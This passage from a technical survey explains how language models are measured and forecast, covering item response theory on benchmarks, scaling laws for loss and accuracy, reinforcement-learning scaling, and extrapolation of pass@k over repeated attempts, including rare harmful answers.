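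The negative discriminations are the best evidence for this, although with 112 language models some of them will be due to chance. The other two findings are weaker evidence than they seem. The two-parameter model does not require a stronger language model to solve everything a weaker one solves. If two language models succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 on every item, the stronger will miss 20% of the items that the weaker gets right. And if every probability above one half is counted as a prediction of success, a flat curve at 0.7 predicts that all the language models will succeed, even though it correctly implies that 30% of them will fail. The study does establish that many benchmark items are useless or misleading for ranking language models.

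One response is to remove those items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a three-parameter model to the answers of more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks, after removing items that nearly every language model solved and items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. The fit was good or acceptable on all five benchmarks by the usual standards. The resulting ability score describes performance on the remaining items, and the fit is good partly because of how those items were selected.

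Another response is to add a parameter for items that even very strong language models sometimes fail. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used the four-parameter model

P(correct) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the guessing floor and d is a ceiling, which they call feasibility. With d = 0.8, no amount of ability raises the probability above 80%. Their method, PSN-IRT, estimates θ with one neural network and the four item parameters with another. They applied it to 12 language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

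They found faults in all the benchmarks. Many items were too easy to measure further progress among the best language models, with difficulties around 1 when those models had abilities above 3. Some items had a guessing floor far higher than luck would explain, which may mean that the questions and answers were in the training data. Two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, had many items with low ceilings, which suggests vague or faulty questions. Chinese SimpleQA ranked best overall but came ninth of eleven on feasibility.

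These diagnoses are plausible for whole benchmarks but doubtful for single items, because PSN-IRT estimates each item's four parameters from at most twelve answers. When a weak language model gets a hard question right, twelve answers are too few to tell whether the cause was leaked training data, luck or an unusual strength. Zhou and colleagues retrained PSN-IRT on random subsets of the items and found that the parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones, but they used the same twelve language models each time.

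PSN-IRT predicted held-out answers with 0.80 accuracy, compared with about 0.72 for the same equation fitted by conventional methods. Another neural method, built on the one-parameter model, reached 0.797, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain.

The method did better at choosing items. Zhou and colleagues compared rankings of the stronger language models with rankings from human votes, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.24 for all the items and 0.90 for the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information. Seven models with 20 of their 21 pairs in the same order would give 0.90, so the result is encouraging but based on very few comparisons.

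### Answers that move together

Local independence means that, once ability is known, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. Five questions about the same passage violate it, because a language model that misreads the passage will probably miss all five. The main effect is that the ability estimate looks more precise than it is. The standard error of 0.4 computed earlier for twenty-five items is correct only if the items are independent. If they are really five groups of five, and the answers within each group are always the same, they provide only five separate pieces of evidence and the standard error is 0.89. An adaptive test that stops at a target standard error would stop far too early.

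To detect such groups, researchers subtract the predicted probability from each answer and correlate what remains between pairs of items, across the language models. Li and colleagues found these correlations close to zero on average, with about 1% of item pairs above 0.20, a common warning level. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), however, tried six arrangements of factors on over 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available language models, and found that dependence between items remained under all of them. The two results can both be true, because a test with thousands of language models can detect dependence confined to a few pairs, and Li and colleagues had already filtered their items.

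### Does an item keep its difficulty?

Measurement invariance fails when the same items get different parameters after being calibrated on two groups of language models, or in two settings, even once the scales have been aligned. For example, a question copied from a web page may be easy for a family of language models trained on that page and hard for every other family. A language model's ability estimate then depends on which items it receives, and an adaptive test can make this worse by giving each language model different items.

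Difficulty seems more stable than discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that translated items mostly keep their order of difficulty, especially in scientific subjects, while their discriminations vary much more between languages. The items that best separate language models in English may therefore be a poor choice for a short test in Telugu.

Part of this instability is noise from small samples. The AISI study split its language models into two halves, calibrated the items on each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. On AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. The highest of hundreds of noisy estimates are mostly high by chance. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised the figure to 68%.

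Items calibrated on people are a harder case. It would be convenient to measure a language model's ability on the human scale by giving it items with known human difficulties. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, tested a version of this with a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated, on a four-point scale, whether they could do 14 digital tasks such as sending a file or scanning for malware. They fitted a Rasch model for rating scales to the human answers and fixed the item parameters. They then had one language model, gpt-oss-120b, answer the same questions in the role of 1,300 invented people, matched to the population by age, education, sex and region.

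An item's infit compares the actual squared distance between answers and predictions with the distance expected under the Rasch model. A value of 1 means that the answers are as unpredictable as the Rasch model predicts. For 12 of the 14 items, infit was between 0.45 and 0.68, so the language model's answers were much more predictable than expected under the human model. The two malware items had values of 1.46 and 1.78, because the language model treated malware scanning as far harder, relative to the other tasks, than people did. The lowest category made up 14–21% of the human answers but only 0.2–0.3% of the language model's. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a test's items agree, was about 0.94 and did not reflect any of these differences.

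Low infit matters because a unit on the Rasch scale is tied to how unpredictably people answer. On a yes-or-no item, a person one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. If a language model in the same position succeeds nearly always, the human curve gives the wrong probability even when it ranks the items correctly by difficulty. Shifting the scale will not correct this.

Song and Hong studied one language model, which imitated people rather than answering for itself, on one questionnaire about self-reported skill. Other work suggests the problem is wider. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models fill in workplace questionnaires as 263 real employees might. A simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19 for a real respondent's. For tests with right and wrong answers, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human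 Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models can largely reproduce which items people find harder, but not how hard the items are or how widely their difficulty varies. For instance, ten language models consistently made the 1,031 items of a Brazilian national examination look easier than they were for pupils.

### A strong common factor can come from the sample

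Factor analysis describes how the language models in a sample differ. Suppose that coding and reading are separate skills, but that every tenfold increase in training compute raises both by one unit. Among language models that differ mainly in compute, the two scores rise together and factor analysis yields one strong factor. A developer then trains one of these models further on code alone, which adds two units to coding and nothing to reading. For that model, an ability estimated from coding items predicts 88% success on reading items where the true rate is 50%.

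Evidence suggests that the factors found so far are partly of this kind. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in leaderboard results was largely a proxy for the size of the language model. When he let size influence the abilities explicitly, the estimated abilities predicted held-out benchmarks better than an approach that ignored measurement error. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the common factor over time on four benchmarks. It explained 92% of the variance among eight language models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. A new kind of training would be expected to produce such a drop, but four language models are far too few to establish it. With only four, the leading factor must explain at least a third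 of the variance whatever the scores are. The 75% found among 156 language models suggests that a large common factor is still there.

The test takers are also not fully independent of one another. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, which makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the factors towards the largest model families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among models that share a developer or an architecture and among accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they come from different companies and no public source connects them.

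It is therefore safest to measure a new language model when the calibration sample contains similar ones. Li and colleagues report that item parameters carried over reasonably well to families and newer language models that they had left out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested prediction methods that rely on a set of reference models and found that removing the strongest references worsened predictions much more than removing the weakest. This is a problem when measuring a language model stronger than all the others, because the references that would help most do not exist yet.

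### More dimensions, item features and what they cost

Yao and colleagues propose a multidimensional repair, also called JE-IRT. Each language model gets a list of numbers M, and each question gets a list Q of the same length, which a neural network computes from the question's text. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(M·Q/|Q| − |Q|)

The direction of Q represents what the question is about, and its length |Q| represents how hard it is. On a question with Q = (1, 0), a language model with M = (2, 0) answers correctly with probability 0.73 and one with M = (0, 2) with probability 0.27. On a question with Q = (0, 1), the second model is more likely to be correct, and a single ability score could not produce both results.

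One version of JE-IRT with only 16 dimensions predicted individual answers better than an earlier method with 252, which was right 74.1% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each benchmark gives 71.1%, so the gain over a crude baseline is small. Adding a new language model requires fitting only its own M, and a tenth of the usual training answers brought accuracy to within half a point of a full joint fit. When a benchmark was left out of the training data, predictions for it were nearly as good as before for MathQA and LogiQA but clearly worse for PIQA and MMLU, so extra dimensions help only with abilities that the training questions cover.

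Using the text of a question is a separate improvement from adding dimensions, and comparisons often mix the two. *Beyond Scores* compares a fit with 35 abilities to a fit with one, which has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on items from a new benchmark. The single-ability fit uses no item features, so it can't estimate a new item's difficulty and has to give every item the same probability. The comparison therefore shows that the item labels are useful, but not that 35 abilities are better than one ability combined with a good estimate of difficulty.

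More dimensions also need more data. In the AISI study, four dimensions meant about 25,000 adjustable numbers for 134 language models. Hardy and colleagues give a clear example of what can go wrong. On held-out answers, a single factor had an AUROC of 0.90, and a general factor plus an independent one for each of the six benchmarks had 0.95. When they also let the benchmark factors correlate with each other, the model matched the observed correlations more closely than any other they tried, and its AUROC fell to 0.77. (Six independent factors with no general one also reached 0.95, so the general factor was not what improved the predictions.)

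Even when the additional abilities are real, estimates of them for a particular language model can be too imprecise to use. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted several factors to 858 items from six benchmarks and gave three of them sensible names: quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. For each of these, it then computed ranges of plausible ranks for the five highest-scoring language models. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or even hundreds of positions.

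## Scaling laws: from training compute to test scores

Item response theory estimates a language model's ability from its answers, so it cannot be applied to a model that does not exist yet. To forecast the results of a planned training run, a developer can train a series of smaller language models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their results, and extend it to the planned size.

### The power law for loss

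The best-established scaling laws describe loss. Loss is the negative log-likelihood per token on text outside the training data, so a loss of 2.1 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.1), or 0.12, for the token that actually comes next. The usual functional form is a power law plus a constant:

L = αC^(−β) + γ

C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The floor γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no predictor can predict every next word with certainty. The amplitude α is the excess over the floor at C = 1, so its value depends on the unit of compute. The exponent β sets how fast the excess shrinks as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−β). With β = 0.15 that factor is 0.71, so halving the excess takes about a hundred times as much compute.

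The floor is hard to estimate because no run comes near it. Suppose the true law is L = 1.2C^(−0.15) + 1.8, with compute in units of the smallest run, and a researcher has runs at 1, 10 and 100 units. She wrongly sets the floor at 1.6 and chooses α = 1.4 and β = 0.121 so that the curve passes through the first and last runs.

| Compute | Loss with floor 1.8 (true) | Loss with floor 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
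| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.10 | 2.06 |

The curves differ by about 0.01 at most over the fitted range and by 0.04 at 100 times the largest run. Because loss falls so slowly at this point, that 0.04 gap means reaching a loss of 2.06 takes about 28,000 units of compute, 2.8 times what she budgeted.

The fitted exponent also depends on the floor in real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results for six language models of the Pythia series and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent fitted to one set of runs was about 0.048 with a low floor and 0.074 with a high one. An exponent is therefore a poor guide to how fast a language model improves unless the floor is also reported.

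### The original laws and their correction

Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives their exponents as 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for the amount of training text and 0.050 for compute. These were power laws without a floor on the loss, so the compute exponent means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. The exponents are small, but the laws held over many orders of magnitude, which made it attractive to forecast an expensive training run from cheap ones.

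In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger language models, a floor, and separate power-law terms for weights and data. They concluded that a developer who doubles the number of weights should also double the training text, and that GPT-3 and other large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. Their paper is usually called Chinchilla, after the language model they trained. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the result under various changes to the analysis and confirmed the advice.

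Hoffmann and colleagues' published numbers were less reliable than their advice to increase weights and data together. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and repeated the third of its three fitting methods. The published curve did not fit the data, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the parameters too coarsely. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the original figure. The interval for the exponent that governs how to divide compute between weights and data should be about 0.045 wide instead of 0.001. The central estimate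 stayed at 0.50, at which weights and data grow at the same rate.

### How far a loss forecast reaches

Even with a corrected fitting program, many curves fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla law to four published sets of training runs in the standard way. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted each set at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

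Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

A forecast over the same distance has nevertheless succeeded. The Marin team trained a series of language models called Delphi, using the same recipe at every size, and registered a forecast for the largest run in advance. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page that documents one of these models, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the final run of 10²³ operations and came within 0.2% of its loss. In the worked example above, an error of 0.2% in loss would correspond to roughly 10% in compute. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single run. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that very different curves can fit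 data of this kind, so a good forecast from one curve does not mean that the data had ruled out the others.

### From loss to accuracy

Few people want a low loss for its own sake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws. Developers therefore try to forecast test scores too, and the common route has two steps. The first fits a power law from compute to loss, often the loss on the correct answers of the benchmark itself. The second fits a sigmoid, a stretched and shifted logistic function, from loss to accuracy:

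accuracy = c + hσ(−s(L − L₀))

Here c is the accuracy of guessing, h the height of the rise, s its steepness and L₀ the loss at its midpoint. With α, β and γ, there are seven parameters per benchmark.

An error in the loss predicted by the first step causes an error in the accuracy predicted by the second, and its size depends on how steep the sigmoid is at that loss. With c = 0.25, h = 0.7, s = 10 and L₀ = 0.8, if the forecast loss is 0.84 and the true loss is 0.80, the forecast accuracy is 53% and the true accuracy is 60%. The same error of 0.04 at a loss of 1.2 changes the accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

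The flat part of the curve also makes the fit unreliable. Suppose all the small language models have losses of 1.2 or more, so they score barely above guessing. Changing L₀ from 0.8 to 0.7 then changes their predicted scores by less than one point, which noise easily hides, but it changes the predicted score at a loss of 0.80 by 16 points. Together, the two errors lead the developer to forecast 39% for a language model that will score 60%.

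The route can work well when the small models already cover part of the rise. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a model with 7.4 billion weights, trained with eight times the largest compute used in the fit, whose loss and combined benchmark score both matched the predicted curves. Results for single tasks are more mixed. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic laws predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56 percentage points. A neural network with no fixed functional form, given the earlier accuracies and the losses on individual tokens, had an average error of 1.99 points. Accuracy improved steadily on some tasks, levelled off on others, and got worse with scale on a few, and no single sigmoid can reproduce all of these patterns.

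### Why accuracy can jump

Accuracy can jump from one language model size to the next even when the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly. A multiple-choice question is usually scored 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose that over four sizes the probability of the correct option rises from 0.20 to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38, while the probability of the most likely wrong option falls from 0.40 to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A benchmark's accuracy jumps if many of its questions change from 0 to 1 at about the same compute. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, these changes happen at different amounts of compute and average out to a smooth rise.

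Answers that span several tokens produce a similar effect. A five-digit result is correct only if all five digits are. If errors are independent, a language model that gets each digit right with probability 0.5 gets the whole result right 3% of the time. At 0.8 per digit it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 0.95, 77%. Forecasting the per-token probability and then converting it to accuracy avoids some apparent surprises, but on some tasks performance still jumps whichever measure one uses.

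### Observational scaling laws

Fitting a scaling law usually requires training a series of language models, which most researchers cannot afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models built with the same recipe at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Compute is a poor scale for comparing models across families, because some recipes produce far more capable models than others from the same amount of compute.

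Ruan and colleagues replaced it with a few capability scores computed from eight standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the benchmark scores that capture most of the differences between language models. The first component, close to a general average, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. Writing S for these scores, the behavioural model has two parts:

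S = θ log C + ν within each family

log-odds of success on a new task = w·S + k across all families

Each family has its own slope θ and intercept ν, while w and k depend on the task and are the same for every language model. Suppose S rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute in two families, but is 0.5 lower in one of them at the same compute. That family needs 3.2 times the compute to reach the same S, and models with the same S should do equally well on the new task. Within families, the first component was close to linear in log compute, with R² above 0.9.

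For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to the 47 language models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4×10²² operations) and predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. The targets included tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden, unpredictable jumps, such as unscrambling words. With more language models along the scale, the jumps were steep sigmoids, and the component scores predicted them much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer language models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions remained accurate. On two benchmarks for agents, they predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, but the test sets contained only one or two language models.

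These results cover language models from 2024 and earlier, and they are easy to overinterpret. Predicting a new model's score on a task requires its scores on the eight standard benchmarks, so the model must already be trained. Forecasting from compute alone also requires a line fitted to the model's family, which doesn't exist for a new training recipe. The dominant first component partly reflects scale when the models in the collection differ mainly in scale, a weakness it shares with other common factors.

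### Item Response Scaling Laws

Observational laws use whole benchmark scores. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, go down to single questions by combining a scaling law with the two-parameter model of item response theory. They found ability to be close to linear in the logarithm of compute, which gives

θ = u log C + v

score = average over the items of σ(a(θ − b))

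where u and v belong to one training recipe. Suppose ability is 0 at 10²⁰ operations and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase. An item with a = 1 and b = 2 then goes from 12% to 50% between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, while one with b = −1 goes from 73% to 95%. One line for the language model thus yields a different curve for every question, and the benchmark's curve is their average.

Truong and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong answers with the probability that the language model assigns to the correct option. Each probability carries more information than a right-or-wrong answer, so calibration needs fewer test takers. In a simulation with the one-parameter model, two test takers were enough to recover the item difficulties almost perfectly, compared with at least 64 for right-or-wrong answers. However, the simulated probabilities came from the fitted equation with only a little noise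 added, and real language models follow it less closely.

The real data came from an existing experiment that trained language models on 25 different mixtures of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights. Saved copies from different points in training bring the total to 6,612 checkpoints, all with answers to 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Truong and colleagues calibrated the items on five randomly chosen mixtures. For the other 20 they estimated ability from 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark, or 500 in total. This is 1.3% of the questions. (Their figure of a 99.9% reduction appears to compare the 50 questions for one benchmark with the total for all ten.)

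The task was to say which mixtures would score highest at 1 billion weights, using only smaller language models. The measure was the share of pairs of mixtures that the forecast put in the right order, for which guessing gives 50%. The ten benchmarks fell into three groups:

- On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge (both school science) and MMLU, the method did as well as the two-step route applied to the probability of the correct answer, which used all the questions.
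- On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA it was more reliable than the alternatives.
- On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande it found no usable trend.

Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to questions that are too similar. The standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, and the standard deviations of discrimination were 0.14 and 0.61. When discrimination is also low, each answer gives little information about ability.

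Truong and colleagues also split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated ability on the easy half and used it to predict the scaling curve for the hard half. They then used ability on ARC Easy to predict the curve for ARC Challenge. The predicted curves were close to the real ones in both cases. They expect this to work when two benchmarks are built to measure the same skill, and they suggest checking that the abilities estimated from the two benchmarks correlate. For the two ARC tests the correlation was 0.99.

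That check is weaker than it looks because the checkpoints vary widely in size and training time, which can make scores correlate even on benchmarks that test separate skills. Most of the ten benchmarks correlated strongly with each other, even though their questions range from science to social situations.

The extrapolation is also short. No forecast goes beyond 1 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the score is for ranking mixtures, so a forecast could be ten points too high for all of them and still be perfect. The split was by mixture and not by size, so the calibration data apparently included language models as large as the target. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs item difficulties from earlier answers, which limits it to established benchmarks, and they present it as a complement to ordinary scaling laws. (They also apply it to repeated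 attempts at the same question.)

### How often downstream laws fail

Scaling laws for test scores, often called downstream laws, look better in papers that select suitable tasks than they do when all tasks are counted. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from a 2024 study and classifies how accuracy changed on each as loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow the simple curve proposed in the field, a straight line after a transformation of the loss. On the other 28, accuracy got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

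Even a good trend between loss and test scores can depend on a seemingly incidental choice, such as the text used to measure loss. Comparing language models trained on different texts requires measuring their loss on a common text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama appeared to be the better training text when loss was measured on C4, but C4 appeared better when loss was measured on computer code. On another test, HellaSwag, the two were equal when loss was measured on C4, but C4 was far ahead when loss was measured on code.

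They then compared the 2024 study with a later one that shared ten of its tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer options, among other changes. BoolQ showed a trend only in the first study, because the language models in the second covered too narrow a range of loss.

The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and one family of curves, and the BoolQ case also shows why it should not be taken as a general success rate. Some of the irregular tasks might become regular with a wider range of language models, and a sudden jump counts as a failure here even though a sigmoid could fit it afterwards. The figure is still strong evidence against assuming that a new task will scale predictably. The average error of 3.56 points in the newer comparison on 66 tasks suggests that sigmoids have not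 solved the problem.

### Language models trained with reinforcement learning

All the laws so far concern pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a law for this stage:

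R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, R₀ its starting value, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain from R₀ to A is reached, and B the steepness. The fraction of that gain achieved is a logistic function of log compute. The law was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a language model with 8 billion weights, and the run followed the extrapolated curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling varied with the training recipe, and computing one layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted A from 0.52 to 0.61. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result shows extrapolation to twice the compute with no change of task.

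In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also varied the task. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of each run. Both fitted closely, with an average R² above 0.99. When training continued to step 350, nearly double the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted and the line increasingly overshot. The quality of the early fit did not indicate which curve would extrapolate better. Predictions were generally good for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning.

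Short runs cannot be used to estimate the ceiling either. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that A is not identifiable until the curve starts to flatten, so they used the straight line. They trained small language models on chess games and then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, in 36 combinations of the two stages. Loss after pre-training predicted the share of puzzles solved after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, and the correlation was strongest at the highest reinforcement-learning compute. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in 14 checkpoints of a mathematics model with 1 billion weights.

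Loss therefore seems to remain a useful first step even when reinforcement learning follows, at least within one recipe and one subject. But most of the evidence consists of correlations and fits across completed runs. When Shen and colleagues left out existing runs one at a time, their law predicted these well from the observed pre-training loss, but this tests held-out prediction rather than extrapolation. They also use the law to recommend how to divide compute for chess models of up to 2 billion weights, although the largest model they trained with reinforcement learning had 680 million.

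## Repeated attempts and rare failures

Developers can also use computing power after training, by letting a language model attempt the same problem many times. They then extrapolate over the number of attempts instead of the amount of training compute. The same mathematics applies to rare failures, because a chatbot that hardly ever gives a harmful answer still has millions of chances to give one.

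### One item, many attempts

Suppose a language model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, pass@k is 65% at k = 10 and 99.5% at k = 50. The probability that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k, because each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor, here 0.9.

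The true p is unknown, and using an observed success rate in its place makes this formula's answer biased. The standard estimator instead computes the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method requires at least k attempts at every item. Estimating pass@k for a larger k requires extrapolation.

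A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026) work out this distinction in detail in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Suppose the correct answer comes up with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. Then pass@20 is 99.9%, but a vote among many attempts will almost certainly return the wrong answer, and adding attempts makes this more likely. Software tests or a proof checker can identify the correct attempt, but most uses have no such check. Harmful behaviour requires no selection, because a single bad output may be enough to cause harm.

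### Why the average looks like a power law

In 2024 Brown and colleagues found that failure averaged over a benchmark falls much more slowly than exponentially, roughly as a power of k. (Strictly, the power law describes −log of the average pass@k, which almost equals the average failure rate once that rate is small.) *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, with language models from 2024 and earlier, to confirm that failure on each item falls exponentially. It explained that the average falls more slowly because the items differ in p.

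If half the items in a benchmark have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average p is 0.5, which would give a pass@10 of 99.9%. The true figure is 83%, because ten attempts solve all the easy items but only about two thirds of the hard ones. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average p always overstates pass@k when items differ.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with exponent −1. If p is spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, the average is 0.99^k/(k + 1). The table adds a third case, in which 1% of the items are impossible and the rest have p spread evenly between 0 and 1.

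| Attempts k | p from 0 to 1 | p from 0.01 to 1 | 1% impossible, the rest from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0036 | 0.0198 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00000004 | 0.0110 |

The first two cases differ only in the hardest 1% of items. Their failure rates are nearly the same at ten attempts but differ by a factor of about 23,000 at 1,000 attempts. On a benchmark of 100 items, chance alone moves the share of items still unsolved after ten attempts by about 3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between any two columns. Data at small k therefore cannot determine the failure rate at large k, however well a curve fits them.

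Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k, average failure falls as k^(−r) if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(r−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. An even spread of p has r = 1. With r = 0.5, more items have p near zero, and cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts. The result also explains an exception in the data on harmful requests, where the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. That model eventually gave a harmful answer to every request, so it had no tail of items with p near zero.

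### Extrapolating from few attempts

It makes sense, then, to fit the distribution of p across items and calculate pass@k from it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this method on synthetic data with a known exponent, and its estimates of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of those from a line fitted to the averaged curve.

Kazdan and colleagues tested such forecasts on real data. They had 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and used a small part of them to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their method assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a two-parameter family that includes the even spread from 0 to 1, and fits the parameters by maximum likelihood. It made the most accurate forecasts across language models and datasets. The earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues underestimated pass@k at large k.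 A regression on the averaged curve did worst and often predicted success rates above 1. That regression was a weak baseline, though, because it fitted a power law to pass@k itself instead of to −log(pass@k), which can never give a rate above 1.

A beta distribution always implies a power law at large k. It excludes both the gap near zero in the second column of the table and the impossible items in the third, so the tail depends on the choice of functional form wherever the data do not constrain it. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check values of p below about 1 in 10,000.

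Item response theory is another way to describe the spread of p. Truong and colleagues replace p with σ(a(θ − b)), so that the whole pass@k curve can be calculated from a language model's ability θ and the items' known parameters a and b. They tried this on 12 language models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts each, and call the evidence preliminary. The approach is weakest at large k, where the hardest items matter most, because calibration cannot determine the difficulty of an item that no language model has solved.

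The ranking of two models can also change with k. On one group of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a base model solved 36.3% at k = 1 and a version trained further with reinforcement learning solved 33.5%. The curves crossed near k = 4, and at k = 64 the trained version was 4 percentage points ahead. In earlier work on reasoning problems, by contrast, the trained model's advantage shrank as k grew.

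*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that the failures remaining when a curve levels off are not all impossible items, because at any finite k some are due to bad luck. An item with p = 0.00001 has a 99% chance of still being unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Whether an item counts as impossible also depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) notes that even drawing tokens at random would produce a correct solution after astronomically many attempts.

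### From a test to millions of uses

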